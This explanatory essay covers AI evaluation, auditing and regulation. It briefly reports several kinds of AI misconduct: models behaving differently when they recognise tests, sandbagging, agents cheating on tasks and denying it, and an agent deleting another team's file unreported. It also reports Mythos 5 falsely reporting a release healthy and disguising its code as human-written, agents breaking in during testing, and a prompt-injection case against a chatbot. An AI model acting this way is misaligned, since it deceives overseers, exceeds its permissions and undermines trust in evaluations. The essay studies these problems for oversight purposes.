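Anthropic's measure for Mythos 5.2 relies on the model's internal state rather than what it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator uses tools to read this state during a test conversation, and a judge scores the conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Apollo's figure comes from a different measure, so comparing it with Anthropic's does not show which company's model recognises tests more often.

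Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. Without one, readers can only calculate how bad the problem might be. Suppose a model passes all 60 trials, but recognises the test in 43% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 34 or so trials then help show how it behaves elsewhere, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 4.9% to 8.4%. If it recognises the test in every trial, the results set no upper limit at all.

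A model might deliberately do badly in a capability evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. A company might then release a dangerous model, believing it had stayed below the threshold. Anthropic's June report has a section on this possibility and another on experiments that suppress the internal signs of awareness. Comparing a model's behaviour with and without those signs seems the most direct way to get the estimate that cheema wants.

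Cheating can inflate test scores, because an agent that finds a shortcut past the marking scheme gets credit for work it has not done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The US standards agency NIST warns that the problem may grow if more capable models also become better at finding new ways to cheat.

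Cheating is also a tendency that matters in its own right, since an agent that fools a marking scheme may fool an employer. The security company Gray Swan measures it on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. These are some of the results from December 2026, most of them from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the last from Faisal:

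| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Differences this large are unlikely to be chance, and they suggest that a developer's choices strongly influence how often its models cheat. The low figures are harder to interpret. Repeats of a scenario are not independent, so for predicting behaviour in new situations, the sample size is closer to the 25 scenarios than to the total number of runs. Even if a model never cheated in any of the 25, and they were a random sample of agents' work, it could still be prone to cheating in up to 11% of situations. The model with the lowest rate also shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

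### Whether safety belongs to the model

Better tests could reduce all these problems, but some critics think testing a model is the wrong way to look for safety. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of a model. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes their comparison of a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad ends.

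Some argue that a model can lack the information it needs to prevent misuse. If a model is asked to write a polite letter asking customers to confirm their bank details, a bank could send the letter honestly and a thief could send the same text to steal money. The harm depends on who sends it and where the replies go. The model lacks this information, and a thief has every reason to hide it. They conclude that no amount of training will let the model make the right decision every time, and that developers who try to fix safety in the model alone are unlikely to succeed.

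The same is true of honest users. When a system wrongly flags a claimant, she loses her rent money only because the county stops her payments before asking any questions.

Safety engineers have long assessed systems for particular uses. They assess a self-driving car, for example, for particular roads and speed limits rather than for driving in general. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" safety, in which AI laboratories look for dangers that do not depend on a particular application, such as a model's ability to explain how to make a bomb or to evade human control.

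Two months after Narayanan and Kapoor's article, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some precautions belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or its context. O'Keefe thinks blanket statements that rule out either kind are unhelpful.

Astra's hacking ability shows why testing the model itself matters. A model that can break into well-defended browsers is dangerous in a very large number of settings, and only the developer can test for that ability in time. A county office could not run such a test and would have no reason to try. Society could not wait until after release to see what happened, because attackers would have the model too. If the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it could never take them back.

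Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that even hacking is not harmful in itself, because the skill that breaks a browser also helps its maker repair it. Both companies' decisions support this. Anthropic offers the version with fewer safeguards to organisations that apply for access for cybersecurity or biomedical research (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI plans to widen access for defenders. Whether the capability does harm therefore depends on who uses it. But the developer decides who gets access, and without testing the model it would not know that this decision is important.

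The disagreement is therefore narrower than the two titles suggest. A capability evaluation can show that a model is too dangerous to give to everyone, but not that it is safe for a particular use. The county, for example, has to test for itself whether the model is safe for reading its handwritten forms.

### Using a model before releasing it

A model can cause harm before its release because developers first put new models to work inside the company. A developer that does this is also the deployer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment for this reason.

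Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was making research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. According to Anthropic's June report, Mythos 5 reported that a software release was healthy without checking it properly, and on another occasion tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. A developer using a model with these habits needs someone to check the model's work, just as a bank deploying it would.

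Testing can be dangerous, as in the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, which Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) discuss in *AISN #79*. OpenAI believes the safeguards it was using for customers at the time would have prevented the break-in. But testers have to remove safeguards to find out the most a model can do, which leaves little except the test environment to restrain a highly capable model. A capability evaluation therefore needs its own precautions, including isolation from the internet and someone who can stop the test.

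After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen these precautions, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It now treats unauthorised actions by a model as a risk during development as well as after release. In its September report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

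These events are a good reason to require earlier testing. If a threshold applies only on release day, a company can use a model for months without knowing that the model has crossed it. Testing during training, and again before giving a model access to the developer's own systems, would make more sense. The July incident showed that people outside the company also bear some of this risk, although they have no contract with the developer.

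### What the frontier laws require

Until recently, developers did all this testing voluntarily. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most capable, or "frontier", models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes three common elements: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company explains how it will manage severe risks.

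California's law, SB 53, came first and inspired the other two. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. The companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own ways of managing risk and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those methods. It also gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. Lawmakers hoped to gather evidence that would help them write better rules later.

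The EU's AI Act also leaves much of the method to developers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and evaluate their models, including by simulating attacks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model.

None of these laws sets a pass mark like OpenAI's Critical threshold. The American Enterprise Institute defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and the short useful life of ExploitBench supports that argument. But a company that sets its thresholds too high can follow its framework and still release a dangerous model. Disclosure helps only if someone competent reads the documents and can object. For example, Mowshowitz could criticise Anthropic's biology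 threshold because Anthropic had published enough information about it.

The laws also focus on severe risks, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks. Testing by the developer makes most sense for these risks because they arise in so many contexts. A wrongly suspended rent payment is not one of these risks, and the laboratory could probably comply with all four laws without measuring how well its model reads handwriting.

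## Who checks the developer's claims

A developer decides how to test its own model, what result would count as dangerous, and whether the model has reached it. It also loses money each week it delays a release. Outsiders cannot know whether its reports are honest unless somebody independent can check the evidence behind them.

Other industries use independent audits, in which a body outside an organisation's control examines the organisation's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed version for the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would need deep but secure access to non-public information.

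### Audits, tests, certificates and inspections

People often call any outside check an audit, but these checks differ in who decides what to examine.

| Kind of check | Who decides what to examine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned test | The client | An answer to the client's question |
| Certificate | Whoever wrote the standard | A statement that something met the standard on a given date |
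| Government inspection | The state | Evidence on which the state can act |
| Independent audit | The auditor, within an agreed scope | A reasoned conclusion about the organisation's claims |

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra was closer to a commissioned test than an audit, because it did not examine whether OpenAI had followed its own release procedures.

A certificate for a toaster stays true as long as the factory makes the same toaster, but a developer can change its model overnight. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse when one of those assumptions stops being true.

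The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, already test models before release, and have found problems that developers then fixed. Companies take part in these tests voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues argue against a compulsory system in which government does all the auditing, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and the technology changes quickly. They also think it unwise to give one institution all the power over AI oversight. They propose that private bodies do the audits, while public authorities set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors.

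### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs access, expertise, independence and the freedom to publish, and these can conflict.

Developers worry about giving auditors access because a leak could expose trade secrets or help someone steal a model. Companies considering a merger handle a similar problem by letting a small, separate team read confidential files in a controlled room. AI auditors could do the same, or work on the company's premises. Software can also let an outsider test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this, though only on small systems not in commercial use. The auditor's tests have to stay secret too, because a company that can watch them can prepare its next model for them.

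Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of them have probably worked for a developer or hope to. Requiring more expertise can therefore make it harder to find independent auditors. Large audits would need teams from several organisations, since someone who can assess a biological threat may know little about computer security.

An audit is useful to people outside the company only if the auditor is free to publish the findings. Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, and developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone else sees the results. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors publish a shortened report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditors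 sometimes do.

### The four assurance levels

Auditors might report no serious problem after three weeks of work or after three years. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence such a report deserves. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and company statements | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
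| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internal workings, logs, decision records and staff | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, staff and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Sabotaged monitoring, or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of cheating that nobody has foreseen |

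At AAL-1, auditors send requests to the model much as a customer would, but they can also compare versions, read the model's written reasoning and switch off its filters. They interview a few key people and take most of the company's other statements on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

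At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They rerun some of the company's tests to see whether it reported only the flattering results. They compare the official release procedure with what staff say happened, and look for signs that the model did badly on purpose. They also check that the model they are examining is the one customers use. AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the leading companies. It would suit a decision like Anthropic's on whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed its biology threshold, where the company's judgement mattered as much as the scores.

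At AAL-3, auditors have the authority to examine anything and follow major training runs and releases as they happen. They also account for the company's computing power, because a company that cannot explain what thousands of its chips were doing for a month may have trained a model it has not disclosed. Someone other than the company has to pay for the audit.

AAL-4 is for readers who assume that a well-resourced company is actively trying to cheat. It is based partly on the verification of arms control treaties and could be used to check an agreement between the United States and China. Several teams would work independently, inspect buildings at short notice and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year,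 if large investments began soon.

The most important difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because the lower two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. Someone who trusts a developer's honesty but not its thoroughness could rely on AAL-2, but anyone who doubts its honesty needs an audit at AAL-3 or above, and such audits barely exist.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

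An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still be wrong about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen.

The auditor may examine the wrong system. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so a good result for Fable 5 would be weak evidence about the risk from Mythos 5. The company may also change the system after the audit, for example by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as in the county's trouble with handwritten forms. And a company with a well-protected public product may store the model itself carelessly, so that a thief could copy it and run it without the safeguards the auditor approved.

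The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good argument for auditing OpenAI as a company, not just its public products. The break-in began in an internal test that lacked those products' safeguards, so an accurate audit of the products could still have missed the danger.

Under the proposal, auditors therefore examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Governance includes who can approve a release, what happens when staff object, and whether people cut corners. Auditors can also use this information to judge how far to trust the company's documents, since a safety report is less credible if its author's bonus depended on an early launch.

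The proposal doesn't cover companies that only build on or use somebody else's model, so it leaves out both the integrator and the county. Brundage and colleagues focus on developers because one improvement to a model can benefit every product built on it. They also argue that an audit of a company further along the chain is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model. That is true of the fraud tool, but auditing the laboratory is not enough either, because even a faultless audit there would not reveal that the county stops payments before asking questions.

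### What outside checks look like now

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed current practice in December 2025, they concluded that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist. Most evaluators had no better access than ordinary users. Some developers' reports mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, and many left out how the tests worked. Evaluators concentrated on what models could do and seldom looked at how companies made decisions. They usually assessed a model once, and companies often updated their systems without inviting anyone back. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

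Some of the authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits. This warrants some caution about the solution they propose, but less about the problems they report, since they are describing weaknesses in their own field. Access has since improved in at least one case, when SecureBio was able to test GPT-6.2 Astra with its filters off.

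### When the audited company pays

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after using misleading accounts to hide large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, slightly more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen would have risked both kinds of income by challenging the accounts.

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients, but Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. They mattered much more to the Houston office that handled the account. A rule limiting how much of a firm's income can come from one client would therefore not have helped much, because the people making the judgement can depend on a client even when their firm does not.

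Suppose an AI auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer, expects to keep the contract for four more years, and will lose it by reporting a serious problem. Reporting the problem would cost the auditor $4 million. If a concealed problem has a one-in-ten chance of coming to light, an auditor that cares only about money will report it only if the penalty for concealment is more than $40 million. A small research group could not pay that much, so the threat of such a penalty would not influence it much. Most auditors also care about their reputation and the truth, but a good system should not depend on those motives.

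Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies could not shop around for the most lenient offer. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. A public-interest body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts of interest have remained a problem in financial auditing since those reforms.

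They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. This seems the most important remedy, because the others leave the client free to replace an auditor it dislikes. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the auditor. Reporting a problem would then no longer lose the auditor its contract, so the cost in the example would largely disappear. This change is more urgent in AI than in accounting, because Andersen had thousands of other clients, while an auditor of frontier models has only a handful of possible ones.

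### California's two audit laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that begin to regulate AI auditors. SB 813 covers which auditors the state recognises as experts, and AB 1405 covers who may sell certain audits.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how these organisations apply, what criteria they must meet and when they can lose their status. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the hope of being hired again could still influence the assessment.

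Both laws define a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. SB 53 already makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of how a developer follows it would probably count. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon might not count unless it formed part of such an audit. Because the definition does not mention frontier models, it could also cover an audit of the county's fraud tool if state law required the controls that the auditor examined.

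AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. The bill bars auditors from assessing their own work or a company in which they have a compromising interest (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Someone who had an important role in the matter under audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before auditing it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence instead. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

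The rule for auditors who go to work for the developer is much weaker. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the developer within days.

The auditor must give its report to the audited company, including a description of anything it could not examine. This description is useful because it requires an auditor with poor access to disclose the problem. But AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report. Designated organisations must send the state an annual account of their methods and funding, not their findings about particular companies.

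Neither law requires companies to undergo audits, despite the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 expressly rules out such a requirement, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. By contrast, a July 2026 Illinois law requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

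Passing an audit does not protect a company from being sued. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The company could cite the audit as evidence of care, and the person suing could presumably cite any warnings in it. The 2025 draft of SB 813 would have given certified developers a strong defence against some civil claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Dropping this defence gives companies less reason to pay for an audit, but also less reason to look for a lenient auditor to get legal protection.

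OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. It objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing, and that companies might face rules that varied from place to place.

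SB 813 partly answers this objection by requiring the agency to follow existing standards and accept audits done for similar rules where practicable. But state requirements are already starting to differ. A proposal in Massachusetts would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the three companies disagree about it. A developer could face an annual audit in Illinois, three a year in Massachusetts and an optional one in California. If each state accepted the others' audits, companies would avoid much of this duplication and still be audited.

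### Auditors inside the company

On 7 December 2026, three months after Newsom signed the two laws, California legislators introduced a much stronger bill, AB 1, the ASSURE Act. It would station independent evaluators inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The bill would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and would count AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. State officials could halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026).

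The state's Department of Justice is co-sponsoring the bill, and individual researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed it, though their support does not commit their employers. The bill may face a federal challenge. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal law, not yet formally introduced, that would override state rules on developing AI models for three years.

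Embedded evaluators would address the problem of timing. An auditor who arrives shortly before a release cannot prevent an accident during training or internal testing, which is when the July break-in happened. An embedded evaluator could see that a test was about to run without its usual safeguards and warn officials who had the power to stop it. Embedding evaluators resembles the continuous oversight of AAL-3, so California may be asking for a kind of audit that few people yet know how to do.

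However, being inside the company does not make an auditor independent. Andersen had staff permanently in Enron's headquarters, with excellent access and daily contact with their client's managers. Evaluators in an AI laboratory would face the same pressure, and would probably need to rotate regularly and work for an employer that the laboratory could not replace.

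## Where the developer's duty ends and the deployer's begins

An audit can confirm that the laboratory tested its model honestly, but the county can use the result only if somebody passes it on. The county will also learn things about the fraud tool that its suppliers need to know. The line between the developer's duty and the deployer's therefore depends partly on what each must tell the other.

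### What the parties must tell each other

The county should know what the tool is for, because a tool that picks out files for a second look may be a poor guide to whose money should stop. It should know about failures its suppliers have already found, such as the trouble with handwriting. It should also know how the tool was tested, since 95% accuracy on typed forms from a large city is weak evidence of how accurate the tool will be in a rural county where pensioners write by hand. The county should hear about changes to the tool, because its own checks apply only to the version it checked.

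Deployers, in turn, have to report incidents and unexpected uses to the integrator. Suppose 50 counties use the tool and each wrongly suspends two pensioners' benefits. Two cases look like bad luck to any one county, but if the counties reported them, the integrator would see a hundred with the same cause. The integrator also cannot test for a use it has never heard of, such as caseworkers feeding in medical letters.

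EU law requires more of the integrator than of the laboratory. Once the high-risk rules begin in December 2027, the integrator will have to supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists their contents, which include the tool's intended purpose, its accuracy in tests, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions also cover foreseeable misuse, planned changes, software updates and, where appropriate, how well the tool works for particular groups. An integrator that knew about the handwriting problem would have to mention it.

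But the integrator may not know, because the laboratory's duty is vaguer. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the laboratory must give companies that build on its model a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include the model's tasks, size, formats and licence, and information about the data used to train and test it. They do not include test results, error rates or known failures. The laboratory must record its evaluation results, but it only has to show them to regulators who ask. It could cover every item on the list without mentioning handwriting. The integrator could reply that such documents do not explain the model's limitations, which seems right, since the list is only a minimum.

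The integrator can take that argument to the AI Office through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July. The channel is open to companies that build systems on somebody else's model. They must identify themselves, explain why they qualify, and give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the complaint. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the accused developer can get access to the file, which the Commission keeps for ten years after closing it. A small software company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't replace. The county can't use this channel because it only uses the tool. The AI Office's general complaints form excludes complaints about developers' duties for their models.

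The rules on passing information back up the supply chain are less developed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that had support or input from Apple, Microsoft and others, finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify each other about modifications. A customer that modifies a system does not appear to have a direct duty to tell the original provider. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but they can only report incidents they know about.

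### When a customer takes on the provider's duties

In EU terms, the integrator is the provider of the fraud tool and must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the tool meets the high-risk requirements. But the county takes on the provider's duties under the European Commission's *Article 25* if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk use.

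A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the intended purpose. CERRE works through several examples from recruitment and medicine. Applied to the county, its reasoning gives roughly these results:

| What the county does | Who is then the provider |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name on the tool | The county, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
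| Uses the tool to score its own caseworkers | The county, because managing workers is a different high-risk use |
| Adds bank records that the integrator never assessed | Probably the county |
| Extends the tool from rent support to another benefit | Unclear |
| Lowers the threshold for a flag in the tool's settings | Depends on what the integrator's assessment covered |
| Builds a template that makes a general chatbot rank claims by suspicion | The county |
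| Lets caseworkers summarise claim files with a general chatbot | Unclear |

The threshold matters most in practice, because the county can change it in seconds. The county can adjust it freely if the integrator assessed every setting the tool allows, but if the integrator assessed only one, lowering the threshold might turn a benefits office into the provider of a system whose model it can't inspect. CERRE calls the breadth of the assessment a strategic choice, since a narrow assessment shifts reassessment to customers. A sensible integrator would assess a range of settings and lock the rest.

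The uncertainty about chatbots affects many more organisations. If summarising a file counts as a high-risk use, thousands of offices could become providers without noticing. If it never counts, a caseworker could stop someone's rent based on a summary from a chatbot that nobody had assessed for that purpose. AI agents make this harder still, because their purpose can change without anyone deciding to change it. If the county told an agent to clear a backlog of letters, for example, the agent might start ranking claims by suspicion as an efficient way to get through them. CERRE concludes that Article 25 is poorly suited to such cases. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

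When the duties move to the county, the integrator stops being the provider of that system but must still help. Amendments made in July 2026 specify that this help includes providing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This is more specific than anything Annex XII requires the laboratory to give the integrator.

However, a supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. CERRE notes that the Act does not specify where this statement should appear or whether the supplier must also add technical barriers. If one sentence in the terms of service is enough, a supplier could sell its system to companies that build tools to detect benefit fraud and leave them to do the assessment without its help.

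A separate rule may limit this opt-out. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including the model, must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This rule has no opt-out, so the supplier may still owe help as the maker of a component, but CERRE considers the point unclear. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for some of these contracts, which could help small integrators that would otherwise have to accept whatever the laboratory offers.

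### The test for fine-tuned models

Many integrators fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. The Act's rules for models apply separately from its rules for systems. Someone whose fine-tuning significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk can become the provider of a new model, with duties of their own. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission decides this. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

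Suppose the laboratory used 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train its model, so the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. The model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The integrator trains it once on 50,000 old claim files of about 2,000 tokens each, a token being a word or part of one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10¹⁹ here. The threshold is about 330,000 times that amount.

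Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that fixed thresholds apply instead if the integrator doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the laboratory used. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ for others. Even the lower threshold is more than 500 times the computation the integrator used.

The test is easy to apply and spares small companies a lot of paperwork. But the amount of computation used is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that some institutions have fine-tuned openly released models on fairly small datasets and quickly altered their capabilities. A company could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests while staying far below the threshold. Even a company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes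 and new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

This weakness matters less for the fraud tool, because the integrator is responsible for the finished tool however little computation it used. The county could also become the tool's provider if it fine-tuned the tool and this affected compliance in a way the integrator had not foreseen in its assessment. The weakness matters more for products that are not high-risk, because there may be no thorough assessment of the system to make up for the missing assessment of the model.

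### Role, contract or control

The EU starts from legal roles, an approach the software industry likes. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), the trade association that opposed California's audit laws, argues in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* that each company's responsibilities should fit its role, so that no company has to control things beyond its reach. It bases this partly on what each company knows, and considers deployers usually best placed to organise human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints.

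This matches the county case fairly well, and a company can work out its role before anything goes wrong. But the argument depends on what companies in each role typically know. A laboratory that runs the model on its own servers may be able to learn a lot about how customers use it, and a rule based only on roles could reward the laboratory for not finding out. The association also represents software sellers, which benefit if much of the oversight falls to their customers.

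Privacy law has been cited as a precedent because it distinguishes a "controller", which decides why and how to process personal data, from a "processor", which follows the controller's instructions. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, concludes in *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* that AI developers and deployers do not always fit neatly into these categories. It looks instead at who actually influences each use of the data.

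AI developers told the regulator that they were controllers while building a model but mostly not once a customer was using it. The regulator largely rejected this for models that customers can reach only through the developer. The developer has already chosen the training data, design and safeguards, which shape what happens to personal data later. It is therefore unlikely to be only a processor, and may well be a joint controller with the customer. Joint controllers need not be equally responsible for everything. For example, the laboratory might answer for how its servers handle claim files, and the county for deciding to send them. If the laboratory also uses the files to improve its model, it is a controller for that use, even if the county benefits too.

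One technology company told the regulator that joint control creates confusion, and that clear contracts defining each party's role and liability would work better. Contracts can be more precise than a statute, specifying, for example, how many days' notice the laboratory must give before changing a model, or whom the county should call about an incident. But an industry body warned the regulator that the stronger party might push obligations onto the weaker one. The regulator answered that a contract can't override the facts about who has control. Otherwise the laboratory could make the county responsible for retraining the model by writing that duty into its standard terms.

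The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, tries to remove the ambiguity by dividing a system into smaller parts. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), approved in May, has five layers, from the model to the business that uses it, and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component. In its main example, an attacker hides instructions in text given to a customer service chatbot and makes it reveal personal data. The model's developer is accountable for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it. The cloud company is accountable for keeping customers' systems separate, and the integrator for the filters and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deployer is accountable for deciding which data the chatbot could reach and for having a plan for incidents.

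After an incident, this division lets the parties ask which layer's controls failed instead of arguing about blame. It works less well when every component behaves as designed. In the handwriting case, each party could account for its own part, but nobody was responsible for how the parts interact. The coalition does ask a governance team to assign accountability across all layers, but somebody must make testing the combination a separate task. The coalition also departs from its own principle by giving one party primary responsibility for safety controls on an agent's tools and another party supporting responsibility. That is probably sensible, since each party may have a precaution worth taking.

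Control seems the best basis for assigning duties, but who has it is often hard to establish before a dispute, and a small county can't commission a legal study for every purchase. The law can presume that each party has the control typical of its role unless the facts show otherwise. Contracts can then settle the practical details, as long as they don't assign a duty to a party that can't perform it.

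### Openly released weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of this control. An integrator can download a copy and run it on its own computers. The developer can't see how the integrator uses the copy, repair it or withdraw it, and probably doesn't know that the integrator exists.

The EU exempts a developer from preparing the usual documents for regulators and integrators if it releases a model under a free and open licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk or, according to the Commission's FAQ, models that the developer charges for. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains the exemption on the grounds that once the developer no longer controls a model, some obligations become impractical and the burden moves to whoever adopts it.

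A laboratory has little control over how a model is used after releasing its weights. This is a good reason not to require the laboratory to monitor or withdraw the model, but a weaker reason to excuse it from documenting known failures. Documenting a problem with handwriting, for example, requires no control over later use, and the laboratory could do it once, in a note published beside the weights for everyone who downloads them.

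The written-agreement rule does not quite fit open models. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires the integrator to agree in writing with the laboratory on technical help, even though it may never have contacted the laboratory. A public licence might count as the agreement, but most licences promise no help.

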